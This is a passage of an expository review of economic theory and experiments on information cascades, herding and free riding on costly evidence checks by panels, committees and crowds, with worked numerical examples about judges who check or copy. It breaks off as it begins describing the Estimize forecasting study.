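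A choice between approving and rejecting is not responsive, and weak evidence at low cost isn't enough for learning to reach certainty. However confident the record has made everyone, some judges must still find it worthwhile to get evidence strong enough to overturn it. Such evidence can be rare and need not be conclusive. If every check costs at least some fixed amount, learning stops short of certainty whether or not the verdict is responsive. For example, a conclusive check that costs 0.02 is no longer worthwhile once the record is 98% reliable.

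Ali compares these judges with a single planner who sees all the evidence and cares about later decisions as well as the current one. If weak evidence is free, the planner can keep collecting it until she knows the truth. Separate judges who only approve or reject can settle on a wrong answer even with the same evidence available, because none of them benefits from informing the next judge.

Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude from these results that a long line of judges will probably not learn the whole truth in practice, since gathering and processing evidence nearly always takes some effort or money. For a panel of nine, how close the judges get to the truth matters more. Stopping at 97.5% loses little and stopping at 80% loses a lot, but both count as failures in the theorems about very long lines.

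### Paying judges to disagree

If agreement makes checking worthless, a panel could reward disagreement. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, analyse a judge who earns 1 for being right, plus a premium of k times the share of earlier verdicts that went the other way. They take this payment rule from a model by Erik Eyster and colleagues (2014), in which people dislike crowded options and evidence is free. Ivanik and Lukyanov add a cost of evidence.

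In the running example, the second judge now earns a premium k for dissenting from the first approval and none for agreeing. As before, her check contradicts the approval 32% of the time, and both verdicts are then equally likely to be right. She can then dissent and collect k without lowering her chance of being right, so the check is worth 0.32k to her. With k = 0.3, that is 0.096, so she will run a check that costs 0.05.

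If the second judge agrees with the first, their verdict is 94% likely to be right. One contrary result would lower that only to 80%, and a premium of 0.3 is too small to make dissent worthwhile at those odds, so the other seven judges copy the verdict. If the second judge disagrees, the votes are tied and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

Suppose the third judge checks and approves. Approvals now lead by two to one, but the fourth judge would earn only 0.1 more in premium by rejecting than by approving. A check is therefore worth 0.032 to her, so she copies, as does the fifth judge. Their verdicts add no evidence, but they make approval more popular and rejection better paid. For the sixth judge, the difference in premium is 0.18 and a check is worth 0.058, so he checks. Checking can therefore resume after a pause.

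On average, the nine judges make about 2.7 checks and are right about 93% of the time. Three blinded judges who all checked would make slightly more checks and be right 90% of the time. The visible panel is more accurate with fewer checks because it stops checking when the first two checks agree and continues when they don't. Nine blinded judges would be right 98% of the time, but they would make more than three times as many checks as the visible panel.

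Ivanik and Lukyanov's formulas show how the outcome depends on the size of the premium when the line of judges is very long. With 80% checks that cost 0.05 each, they give the following results:

| Premium k | Chance that the final belief is right | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.156 | 80% | 1 |
| Above 0.156, up to 0.8125 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| Above 0.8125 | 98.5% | 4.8 |

A premium of 0.15 has no effect, because 0.32 × 0.15 is less than the cost of a check. Accuracy rises in jumps, each time the premium becomes large enough to make one more confirming check worthwhile.

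A large premium for dissent causes a different problem. If k is above about 0.81, the second judge rejects without checking, because the premium is worth more to her than anything a check could add. Later judges may still check when the votes are more evenly balanced, so the final belief in the table remains accurate. Once k passes about 0.97, though, some judges keep voting against their beliefs even after all checking has stopped. With k = 2, the record eventually supports a belief that is right 98.5% of the time, while individual verdicts are right only about 73% of the time. The majority of a very long line of judges would still match that belief, but someone who relied only on the latest verdict would do worse than someone who relied only on the first.

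The paper's main theorem gives the condition for complete learning, in which checking leads all the way to the truth. It assumes that any fixed fee for checking shrinks towards zero and that each new verdict affects measured popularity less than the last, but not so much less that popularity gets stuck. Learning is then complete from any starting point if and only if, at every belief short of certainty, some check would be worthwhile at the most favourable level of popularity. That level brings the judge as close as possible to indifference between the two verdicts, which is where evidence is most valuable.

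For signals with normally distributed errors and a cost proportional to some power of their precision, this requires the premium k to be at least 1, so that even a nearly certain judge can be tempted to dissent. The power must also be greater than one half, because the value of a weak signal to an indifferent judge grows with the square root of its precision. A cost proportional to precision (a power of 1) meets this second condition, although the same cost stops learning in Burguet and Vives's model. The results differ because a small amount of evidence can change an indifferent judge's verdict but barely changes a numerical prediction.

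The way a panel measures popularity can also stop the premium from working. Ivanik and Lukyanov construct a case with k = 1 and a cost proportional to precision, in which learning is complete if popularity is the share of all past verdicts. It fails if each new verdict instead counts for four fifths of the popularity measure. The first judge acquires a weak signal that moves the shared belief from 50% to about 52%, but her verdict moves popularity from 50% to 90%. This gives the second judge such a strong incentive to vote the other way that evidence is worthless to her. Her vote swings popularity back, the third judge faces the opposite incentive, and the verdicts alternate forever. No later judge checks, and half of the verdicts are wrong, although every judge can see the full history. A platform that based such a premium on the last few verdicts could have this problem.

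If every check has a fixed cost, no premium keeps judges checking forever. The model also takes the premium as given and does not address who pays it or whether the gain in accuracy is worth the money.

### What these models assume

The judges in all of these models are fully rational. They know how accurate other people's checks are and can work out who probably checked and who copied. In the example with costly checks, nine approvals contain only one 80% check, so the odds that the answer is good are 4 to 1, but a judge who mistook them for nine independent checks would put the odds at more than 260,000 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which people make this mistake and become almost certain of a falsehood, so that a wrong consensus grows harder to overturn with time. Overconfidence can instead help later judges, because a judge who overrates her own evidence votes with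 it more often, which reveals it to them.

Most of these judges also give verdicts without reasons. If everyone could see all the earlier evidence and people kept gathering more, a long line of judges would settle on the truth. Partial explanations don't guarantee this. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, wrong cascades can last for ever even if each judge learns exactly what the previous judge's check found. They can also form if judges can pay a small fee for a predecessor's full reasoning, because once the record looks reliable enough, copying the last verdict is cheaper than asking about it.

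In many of the models, each judge sees all the earlier verdicts in order. *Informative Imitation* (2026) instead considers people who see only the last few choices and can't tell how long a run of identical ones has lasted. There, runs become more informative when people without evidence of their own are more likely to join them. The finding that copying adds no information therefore depends partly on how much of the record people can see.

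Finally, the nine judges care only about being right themselves. People who vote in turn on a shared decision also care how others will vote after them, and *Herding with collective preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2012) shows that they can herd too.

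## Theory of panels with a shared outcome, and what members should be told

Suppose each of the nine judges now gains 1 if the panel's majority decision is right, earns nothing for her own accuracy, and can't see anyone else's verdict. Hiding the verdicts made all nine check at any cost below 0.30 when each worked for her own bonus, but it isn't enough with a shared outcome, because each judge can still leave the checking to the others.

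### What one more check is worth

A judge's vote changes a majority decision only if the other members split evenly, which makes her pivotal. An even split also means that their evidence cancels out, so the answer is again as likely to be good as bad. If she tosses a coin at that point, the panel is right half the time, and if she has checked, it is right 80% of the time. Her check therefore raises the panel's chance of being right by

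(chance of being pivotal) × (0.80 − 0.50)

A lone judge's verdict always decides the outcome, so her check is worth 0.30. On a panel of three, her verdict decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so her check is worth 0.096. On a panel of nine, the other eight split four to four with probability 70 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴, or 4.6%, so her check is worth about 0.014.

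Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, gives the general formula. If a panel has 2n + 1 members and each of the others is right with probability 1/2 + x, the chance of being pivotal is

(2n)!/(n!·n!) × (1/4 − x²)ⁿ

The figures above assume that everyone else checks. If the effort of checking lowers a judge's payoff by 0.05, three judges will all check, but with nine, some won't, because the benefit to each is only 0.014. As some stop, votes become less reliable and split evenly more often, which makes a check more valuable. The table shows the resulting equilibrium if all judges behave alike and vote by coin toss when they don't check.

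| Panel size | Value of a check if all others check | Chance that each member checks at a cost of 0.05 | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 0.096 | 100% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 0.046 | 96% | 93.3% |
| 9 | 0.014 | 57% | 86.1% |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 0% | 50.0% |

Even without any copying, the panel of nine is right less often than a panel of three. It makes about five checks on average, but its coin tosses count as much as its verdicts based on checks. With 25 members, a check is worth less than 0.05 even if the other 24 all toss coins, so nobody checks.

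Paying each judge for her own accuracy would bring the value of a check back to 0.30 at any panel size. But the organiser can only do that if the truth eventually becomes known. Otherwise the bonus has to depend on other people's reports.

### Panel size and voting rule

Much of the harm shown in the table comes from the coin tosses, which a panel can avoid by talking before it decides. In *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Koriyama and Szentes (2009) study members who decide simultaneously whether to buy a signal at a fixed cost, then pool their findings and make the best decision those findings support. Up to a certain panel size, everyone buys a signal. On larger panels, some members don't buy or buy only some of the time. The best size, measured by the benefit to everyone affected minus the cost of the signals, is either the largest at which everyone buys or one member larger.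 In their numerical example, with a population of 100, everyone buys on panels of up to 11 members, and the best size is 12.

Exceeding the best panel size does surprisingly little harm in this model. Even when its members settle into their worst stable pattern, an oversized panel does better than one with two members fewer than the best size.

That result requires the value of extra signals to fall steeply at first and more gently later. Koriyama and Szentes show that this holds for normally distributed signals if the two decisions look equally good beforehand, but not for checks with only two possible results, such as those of the nine judges. A second 80% check can confirm the first or cancel it, but can't outweigh it, so it never improves the decision. If nine such judges pool their findings and expect exactly one of them to check, the others have no reason to check, even if checking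 takes no effort. The panel is then right 80% of the time, as often as the judges who copied a visible first verdict.

At a cost of 0.05, three checks are stable too, because each of the three is worth 0.096 and a fourth could only create a tie. So the panel is right 80% or 90% of the time, depending on what the judges expect of each other. The single-check outcome is less likely when evidence varies in strength, because one strong finding can outweigh a weak one.

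Martinelli is more hopeful about very large groups. His voters choose how accurate to be, and each chooses less accuracy as the group grows, but the group can still decide well if getting a little information takes almost no effort. Suppose a voter gains 1 from a right decision and loses x^γ in effort to be right with probability 1/2 + x. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right tends to 100% if γ is above 2, to about 74% if γ is exactly 2, and to 50% if γ is below 2. Koriyama and Szentes reply that in many settings gathering evidence takes some fixed effort, as a juror has to sit through the trial even if he doesn't listen, and that Martinelli's optimistic result then fails. Overseers are in the same position as the juror if they must open a file and read it before they learn anything.

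The voting rule also changes the value of a check. Suppose three judges must all approve an answer before anyone can use it. A judge's vote matters only if the other two approve. If they did so on their own evidence, the odds are 16 to 1 that the answer is good, and a contrary check would lower them only to 4 to 1. If wrongly approving is no worse than wrongly rejecting, she should approve whatever she finds, so her check is worth nothing. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad, as it might be for a drug dose, she should act on a contrary result, and checking is worth about 0.1 on a scale where a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1.

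Persico shows that a rule requiring near-unanimity to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, however hard or easy it is to obtain. Koriyama and Szentes explain that a member's vote rarely decides the outcome under such a rule unless the other members are accurate. If a panel of nine must approve a good answer unanimously, the other eight all approve it 17% of the time when their checks are 80% accurate and 66% of the time when they are 95% accurate.

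Persico's organiser can choose only the size of the panel and how many votes a decision needs. Other economists let her commit to a decision rule that wastes some of the evidence, which can induce members to gather more of it. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) describes a committee that leans towards a proposal but binds itself to reject it unless the evidence is stronger than it would otherwise require. This gives members more reason to look for evidence, and Li and Suen think it may explain why committees often seem overcautious about proposals they like.

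Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, find that the best rule often ignores part of what members report. In the table's panel of five, for example, a check is worth 0.046 but costs 0.05. If the organiser commits to reversing 11% of three-to-two votes at random, a member's vote can also matter when the others are divided three to one. This raises the value of a check to just over 0.05, so all five members check. However, the panel is then right 92.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% under plain majority rule with a few skipped checks, so the reversals don't help in this example. Gerardi and Yariv show that ignoring some of the reported information does help for other values, even after allowing for members who check only some of the time.

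### Asking one member at a time, in secret

Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, find the best procedure when members want the same thing and each can privately buy an imperfect signal. Under this procedure, the organiser picks a member at random, asks her to check and report, and then either makes the decision or picks another member. Members know the rules, but the organiser doesn't tell them their place in the order or what anyone else has reported. If the others check when asked and report honestly, each member does best to do the same.

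Asking judges one at a time avoids unnecessary checks. When nine judges vote at once, four of the checks make no difference if the other five agree. An organiser who asks the judges in turn and stops at the fifth matching verdict reaches the same decisions with 6.2 checks on average. Stopping early also makes each check more valuable, because a judge who is asked knows that no verdict has a majority yet. Her chance of being pivotal rises from 4.6% to 6.7%, and the value of her check rises from 0.014 to 0.020.

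Secrecy matters because that 0.020 is an average over very different situations. A judge who knew the votes stood at four to four would gain 0.30 by checking. One who knew of four approvals and no rejections would gain about 0.001, since her vote could matter only if the last four judges all rejected the answer. Under secrecy, every judge expects to gain 0.020, so if a check costs 0.015, they will all check. But if the organiser shows everyone the record, the judge who sees four approvals will skip her check, and so will the first judge, who knows she is first and expects to gain only 0.014. The judge at four to four has twenty times the incentive she needs, but the excess does not make the others check.

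Gershkov and Szentes also work out when an organiser should stop collecting reports, assuming she always follows the evidence she has when she stops. She stops when the evidence is strong enough, and the strength she requires falls with each further report. The five-vote rule happens to follow this pattern, requiring a lead of five after five reports, three after seven and one after nine.

Five matching verdicts are too many to require if each check takes effort worth 0.05. Suppose the organiser instead stops as soon as approvals or rejections lead by two, and lets the ninth judge break any remaining tie. This rule takes 2.9 checks on average and gives the right verdict 94% of the time, compared with three checks and 90% when three judges vote at once. Under this rule, a judge who has been told nothing gains 0.074 from checking, which is more than the effort it takes, so she checks.

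Showing the record would ruin this arrangement, because a second judge who saw one approval would do best to reject the answer without checking it. Her rejection would create a tie, and the organiser would call more judges, who would do the checking instead. An honest check by her would make the panel only 0.3 percentage points more accurate, which is worth less than 0.05 to her.

An organiser loses nothing by always following the evidence if signals are imprecise enough. But Gershkov and Szentes find that if checks take little enough effort, she could do better by committing to decide against the evidence in some cases, much as Gerardi and Yariv propose. The procedure also works only if judges cannot guess their position. A time stamp or a half-revised draft could reveal part of what the organiser is trying to hide.

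### Advisers who want to be hired

Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, reaches a similar rule for a different problem. A client consults several advisers, such as doctors or consulting firms, then hires and pays only one, who carries out his own recommendation. Advisers don't care whether the recommendation is right, and the client has some private evidence. She wants every adviser she consults to check and report honestly, and wants to choose an action that the remaining advisers couldn't overturn even if they all disagreed with it. If she and the advisers agree on how reliable her evidence is, the procedure that achieves both aims over the widest range of checking costs is to consult them one at a time, tell them nothing about earlier visits, and stop as soon as such an action exists.

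Shen's proof makes the case for secrecy precise by showing that an adviser who doesn't know the history has an incentive to check equal to the weighted average of his incentives under each possible history. If he would check after learning any of these histories, he would therefore also check without knowing which one occurred. But he may check without knowing the history even if he wouldn't check after learning some of the histories, because a strong incentive under one can make up for a weak one under another.

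The two problems differ most clearly in how much incentive the last person consulted has to check. A judge wants the panel to be right, so she has the strongest possible reason to check when she learns that her vote will break a four-to-four tie. An adviser who learns that he is last has no reason to check, because the client will treat whichever action he recommends as the right one and may hire him either way.

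Competition for the job can also tempt advisers to misreport. An adviser who recommends what most others recommend has to share his chance of being hired with them, so he sometimes has a reason to join the minority instead. This temptation is too weak to matter unless the client and the advisers disagree about how reliable her own evidence is, in which case it can prevent every procedure from meeting her aims. For three advisers whose checks are 80% accurate, Shen's condition implies that no procedure meets those aims, however little effort the checks take, if the client thinks her evidence is more than 80% reliable and the advisers think it is at most 60% reliable. Consulting enough advisers solves the problem. Gershkov and Szentes's judges have no such temptation, since they all want the same decision.

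### When seeing the record increases checking

Secrecy is not always best when checking costs some members less than others. In *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2012) consider four people who want to know whether their secrets all match. Each secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and knowing the right answer is worth 1 to each person. Three can look up their secrets for free, but the fourth would have to pay 0.4.

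If the organiser asks the fourth person first, he guesses, because his secret matters only if the other three match. That happens a quarter of the time, so the group gets the right answer 87.5% of the time if he guesses, while looking would leave him with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If he first hears that the other three match, he looks, because a guess would be right only half the time. If they don't match, nobody needs to ask him. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz show that, when all replies are public and the group insists on certainty, the organiser should always next ask the person with the highest cost who would still be willing to look. They add that private messages can sometimes succeed where public ones fail.

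The fourth person learns nothing about his own secret from the other three, only that it matters. On a panel that judges one answer, members also learn from earlier verdicts what the truth probably is. A judge therefore has more reason to check when those verdicts are evenly split than when they are lopsided. How much more depends on the voting rule and on who will vote after her. In the two-round vote of Gersbach and colleagues, the second group does no checking.

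Evidence from outside a panel can also discourage members from checking. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a lobbyist who gives a committee information, and finds that the amount needed to stop any member from gathering her own is the same under every voting rule.

The table sets out the predictions for judges with equally accurate 80% checks.

| | Verdicts visible | Verdicts blinded |
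|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy rewarded | Only the first judge checks, and the rest copy. *Depends on further assumptions:* checking lasts longer if some judges have better or almost free checks, or if dissent earns a premium. | Every judge checks if it costs less than 0.30, whatever the size of the panel. |
| Outcome shared | *Depends on further assumptions:* a lopsided record discourages checking and a balanced one encourages it. The voting rule, differences in cost and the judges still to come all affect the result. | The value of a check falls from 0.30 for a lone judge to 0.096 on a panel of three and 0.014 on a panel of nine. *Depends on further assumptions:* how much accuracy a large panel loses depends on whether weak evidence is almost free, whether members vote or pool their findings, and whether the organiser asks them all at once or in a secret order. |

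## Laboratory tests of herding and of buying information

In theory, when judges can see earlier verdicts and checking has a cost, the first judge checks and the rest copy. Economists have tested this since the 1990s with urns, coloured balls and small cash prizes. Participants copied less and bought more evidence than the theory predicts. They also tended to treat a long run of agreement as stronger evidence than it was, which in some settings did much more harm.

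### Guessing in turn

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first experiment on cascades in 1997. They picked one of two urns at random, and six participants had to guess which one it was. Each urn held three balls, two of one kind and one of the other, so a private draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. Participants took turns drawing a ball for free and then guessing. They heard the earlier guesses but never saw the earlier draws, and they earned $2 for a right guess.

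Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds where the early draws made one possible. If people follow their own draw whenever the evidence is balanced, one in five cascades in this game should settle on the wrong urn.

It is less clear that participants copied for the reason the theory gives. With two mirror-image urns, counting the earlier guesses gives the same answer as working out the probabilities. Anderson and Holt also used urns for which counting gave the wrong answer, and errors rose to as much as 50%. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations and found little support for rational updating. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better.

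### Paying for a draw

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, let participants see the earlier guesses and then decide whether to pay a small fee for a draw of their own. Adding this choice is the change that matters most for free riding. In theory only the first player should pay, but participants bought too many draws for that prediction to fit well.

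Kübler and Weizsäcker explain this by how many steps ahead people reason. To save the fee, the second player has to trust that the first bought a draw and used it properly. The third has to work out that the second probably copied the first, and the fourth has to work out what the third concluded about the second. They estimate that people reasoned only a few steps and that their inferences became noisier with each one.

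Doubt about other players can make buying a draw worthwhile. Suppose draws are right two times in three, and the second player suspects that the first ignored or misread his draw one time in five. She then expects his guess to be right only 60% of the time, and a draw of her own would raise her chance of being right by almost seven percentage points. Since real players make mistakes, some of the purchases that count as excessive in theory were probably sensible.

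In *Information aggregation with costly information and random ordering*, Kraemer, Nöth and Weber also found that people bought information too often. Participants decided in a random order and could buy a signal at a fixed price after seeing earlier decisions. About half of them acted rationally.

Excess buying costs the buyer money but can make a panel much more accurate. With checks that are right 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, about two extra checks on average raise the accuracy of a panel of nine from 80% to 94%, if judges vote on their own results and stop checking once one side leads by two. The second judge pays for a check that doesn't improve her own accuracy, so only the others benefit.

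Some people prefer to look at what others decided. In *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) had participants choose between receiving a private signal and seeing the earlier guesses. A reviewer who has time either to check or to read the tally faces a similar choice. Each participant chose at different points in the sequence, and the best choice depended on the point. Most showed a bias that made them less accurate, and they varied widely in how rationally they chose.

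Free evidence can also reduce buying. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues paid participants for guessing the colour of a jar in which 60 of the 100 balls matched the jar's colour. Everyone received four free draws and could buy five more, each of which reduced the prize. The team varied when participants received the free draws and concluded that this timing determines whether free information crowds out buying.

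Timing should matter because the value of the five extra draws depends on what the free draws showed. Before seeing the free draws, a participant can expect the extra ones to raise her chance of being right by about 8.5 percentage points. After seeing them, she can expect a gain of about 18 points if they split two against two, but less than half a point if all four were the same colour. A reviewer who reads the tally before opening the file is like a participant who has already seen the free draws.

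### Keeping to one's own evidence

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined the data from 13 cascade experiments. The data set was large enough to estimate which choice paid best in each situation given how real players behaved, without assuming that everyone was rational. When people would have done best to follow others against their own signal, they failed to do so in most cases. In these situations they earned 53% of the possible payoff on average, slightly more than by choosing at random.

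The average player went against her own signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, though she should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. In Anderson and Holt's game, if the first two guesses match and the third player draws the opposite, the odds that her draw is wrong are exactly 2 to 1, assuming the second player followed her own draw. An average third player could therefore go either way. If she follows her own draw, she is right only a third of the time, but the fourth player can infer her draw from her guess.

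Later work still finds this effect, but a smaller one. In a 2013 comment on the meta-study, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel used more data and a different measure of success. They confirmed that people give their own signals too much weight, but estimated a significantly smaller deviation than Weizsäcker had. In an experiment by De Filippis and colleagues (2022), cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), people overweighted their own signal only when it conflicted with what others had done. Overweighting is useful to a panel only in such conflicts, because a judge whose check agrees with the earlier verdicts votes the same way whatever weight she gives it.

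Distrust of other players' reasoning can be at most part of the reason people give others' evidence less weight than their own. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), participants guessed the share of red balls in an urn from draws that they or a partner had made. The first of the three experiments had 500 participants in Chennai, India. Participants responded less to a partner's draws than to their own, even when the experimenters passed the partner's draws on accurately. A draw involves no judgment that a partner could get wrong. People seem to give extra weight to evidence because they produced it themselves. This would make an overseer slower to abandon the result of a check she has done, but it would not help if she never did the check.

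### Copied guesses counted as evidence

Once a cascade has started, further matching guesses should carry no information. In *Are longer cascades more stable?*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005) compared games run in several laboratories and found that people in all of them were more willing to follow a bigger crowd.

Herding can lead better-informed people to disregard what they know. In *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2010), one group guessed in turn with weak signals. A second group saw those guesses and received signals strong enough that they should always have followed them. When a strong signal contradicted a cascade, people followed the signal only about a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after seeing five or more identical guesses. They also reported more confidence in the majority's answer with each guess that copied it. A senior reviewer who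 sees a row of routine approvals may likewise discount a fault she has found herself.

Part of this reluctance is reasonable. Real players sometimes follow their own signals when they should copy according to the theory, so a long run of agreement contains more evidence than the theory implies. To isolate the mistake, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, replaced probabilities with addition. Each participant saw a private whole number, positive or negative, and the entries of everyone who had moved earlier. She earned more the closer her entry came to the sum of all the private numbers so far, including hers.

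When participants moved one at a time, the best strategy was to add one's own number to the previous entry. Three quarters of participants did this. Most of the others counted earlier numbers more than once, and their errors carried forward into later entries. Seeing the earlier entries still helped, since participants earned 76% of the maximum and would have earned 71% if they had ignored everyone else.

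The result changed when participants moved four at a time, with each group seeing the entries of all earlier groups but not those of its own members. Suppose the first four numbers add up to 4 and the second four people all draw 0. Each person in the second group correctly enters 4. A member of the third group now sees four entries of 4, which add up to 16, but each includes the same first four numbers. To get the right total, she has to subtract three times the sum of the first group's entries, which gives 16 − 12 = 4. If she adds up everything on her screen, she gets 20.

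People in the third group subtracted, as they should have, about 35% of the time, and people in later groups did so about 10% of the time. More than half of the games ended with estimates about ten times too far from zero. Participants earned far less than they would have by ignoring earlier entries, and would have done best to discount what they inferred from those entries by 98%.

Experiments in which people choose one at a time make this mistake look less harmful than it can be. In an ordinary cascade experiment, the majority is usually right, so a person who overrates it still tends to make the best choice. The mistake does harm when several people react to the same record without seeing each other's reactions, and the next group treats those reactions as separate findings. This can happen on a review platform that works in batches and shows each batch the scores from earlier ones.

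Participants in the addition task knew exactly who had seen what, which reviewers usually don't, so in that respect the mistake was easier for participants to avoid. But people may be better at noticing repetition among opinions than among numbers, and Eyster and colleagues present their design as only a first step towards more realistic settings.

### When seeing guesses helps

Agranov and colleagues found that seeing other people's guesses helped participants even when those guesses contained no new evidence. Their 606 participants played ten games of 20 rounds each. In every round, each person guessed whether an urn was mostly red or mostly green, then received a draw that matched the urn's majority color 60% of the time. In one condition, groups of eight saw all of their members' draws. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses.

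Participants who saw the guesses could free ride by following the majority instead of reading the tally of draws on the screen. They could also mistake seven guesses based on the same draws for seven separate pieces of evidence. Yet they were right about 5% more often on average than participants who didn't see the guesses, and their groups agreed more.

When one colour was well ahead, participants followed the draws and barely responded to others' guesses. When the count was close, they relied heavily on those guesses and made the best choice 79% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw only draws. Participants with high and low scores on a short intelligence test used the guesses to a similar extent, and both groups benefited. The majority's guess seems to have corrected individuals' mistakes in reading a close count.

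Participants in this experiment could not free ride on gathering evidence, because each automatically received a draw in every round. They could only skip the work of interpreting it. On a panel, the benefit would therefore be most likely where every member has already seen the full evidence and others' verdicts help her notice her own mistakes.

In two further conditions, participants saw their own draws but not each other's. Those who also saw their group's past guesses did significantly better than those who saw no guesses, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. The larger groups did better only when the draws were public too. Doubling a panel may therefore add little if its members see each other's verdicts but not the evidence behind them, even if nobody cuts back on checking.

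### Voting when a signal is for sale

Herding experiments have people guess in turn and pay each person for her own accuracy. Committee experiments pay all members for the group's decision and hide the votes until the end, so members can't copy each other's votes but can still leave it to others to gather information.

In *The Curse of Uninformed Voting* (2016), Jens Großer and Michael Seebauer had groups of three or seven choose between two options by majority vote. Before voting, each member could buy an imperfect signal about which option was better. Members bought signals more often in groups that had to vote than in groups that could abstain. But even when they could abstain, many voted without buying a signal, and Großer and Seebauer blame such votes for the groups' poor results in every condition.

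Elbittar, Gomberg, Martinelli and Palfrey compared majority rule with unanimity in *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*. As theory predicts, members bought more information under majority rule, where a vote is more likely to matter. Contrary to the theory, many members voted without information, and those who did were also less inclined to buy it. The economists can account for both habits by assuming that members start with a hunch about the right answer, since someone with a hunch sees less need to buy information and doesn't think of her vote as a random guess.

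Votes cast without checking can do more damage than the missing checks. Suppose that three members of a panel of seven make checks that are right 80% of the time, and the other four vote on hunches no better than chance. The majority is right 77% of the time. If those four abstain, the majority is right 90% of the time. An "I did not check" option would let a panel keep uninformed votes out of the count, but in Großer and Seebauer's experiment people still cast such votes when they could abstain.

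Free riding therefore takes a different form in the two kinds of experiment. People who guess in turn often buy evidence they don't need, while committee members often skip the evidence and vote as if they had it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the shared reward causes the difference, but the pattern matches the prediction that hiding verdicts is not enough to prevent free riding when the outcome is shared.

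### A click instead of a check

None of these experiments tests free riding through careless checking. In all of them, a participant buys a signal with one click or a few words and receives it at full quality. A reviewer who checks a dose has to keep her attention on the leaflet and the calculation, and she may skim the leaflet yet sincerely believe that she has checked.

Participants also have little else to do with their time, and buying a draw is one of the few interesting moves in the game. A reviewer with 200 cases in her queue, however, has less time for the others when she checks one thoroughly, so the excess buying in the laboratory probably overstates how much people would check at work.

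The prize for guessing right and the fee for information are both small. Agranov and colleagues paid subjects $20 for a right guess and $5 for a wrong one, but only for one round, picked at random at the end, so raising one's accuracy by one percentage point in every round was worth 15 cents. With stakes this small, curiosity or a dislike of relying on strangers can easily outweigh the financial incentive.

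The participants, most of them students, also knew how accurate a draw was, which overseers seldom know about their own checks. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals. The professionals fell into wrong cascades less often than a comparison group of students, so experience with other people's decisions may offer some protection.

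## Crowd judgments made alone and in view of others

Participants in urn experiments receive a clue of known quality. In crowd studies, people instead use what they already know to judge something, such as the length of a border or a company's next profits. Researchers compare the answers with the truth, so they can score each person's answer and the group's combined answer separately. When people can see one another's answers, individual scores often improve while the group's score stays the same or gets worse.

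### Closer estimates without a better group answer

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who worked in groups of 12. The students estimated each of six facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders registered in 2006, five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' estimates for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's estimates for the other two. Each estimate within 40% of the truth earned money, and closer ones earned more, but students earned nothing extra for agreeing with the others or for being more accurate than them.

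When participants saw the others' estimates or the average, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for anyone consulting the group.

The group's error did fall slightly, but possibly only because of the particular questions asked. A few huge overestimates had pulled the displayed averages far above the truth. Most people's first guesses for the number of assaults were too low, but the average was 135,051, and the right answer was 9,272. After seeing an inflated average, people raised their estimates towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues note this shift and warn that other questions might produce a different one.

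The experiment shows how people respond to each other's answers, but not whether seeing those answers makes them work less. Participants answered from memory and were not allowed to look anything up, so they could not cut back on research. The team recorded their confidence but not their effort.

Using the same data, Farrell (2011) argued in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that seeing other estimates had made individuals more accurate. In their *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) agreed, but explained that this follows from arithmetic and does not mean that the group had learned anything. For any set of estimates,

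(error of the average)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the estimates

When estimates move closer together, their variance falls. If the error of the average stays the same, the individual errors must then shrink too.

The average can even get worse while individual judgments improve. Suppose a company is about to report earnings of 100 cents a share, and four analysts working alone forecast 110, 90, 105 and 95. They are wrong by 7.5 cents on average, but their errors cancel out and the consensus (the average forecast) is 100. Now suppose they publish in turn, and each one after the first moves halfway from her own forecast to the average of those already published. They publish 110, 100, 105 and 100. The average individual error has halved to 3.75 cents, but the consensus is now 103.75.

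The consensus is worse because the first analyst's opinion now makes up 55% of it instead of 25%, while the last analyst's makes up only 12.5%. The second analyst had evidence that would have cancelled the first one's error, but she published only half of it.

### The Estimize trial

Estimize is a website where users forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users that Da and Huang (2019) studied in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in other industries. Users earned points for forecasts more accurate than Wall Street's consensus. Before forecasting, they could open a page that showed the current Estimize consensus and every user's forecast.

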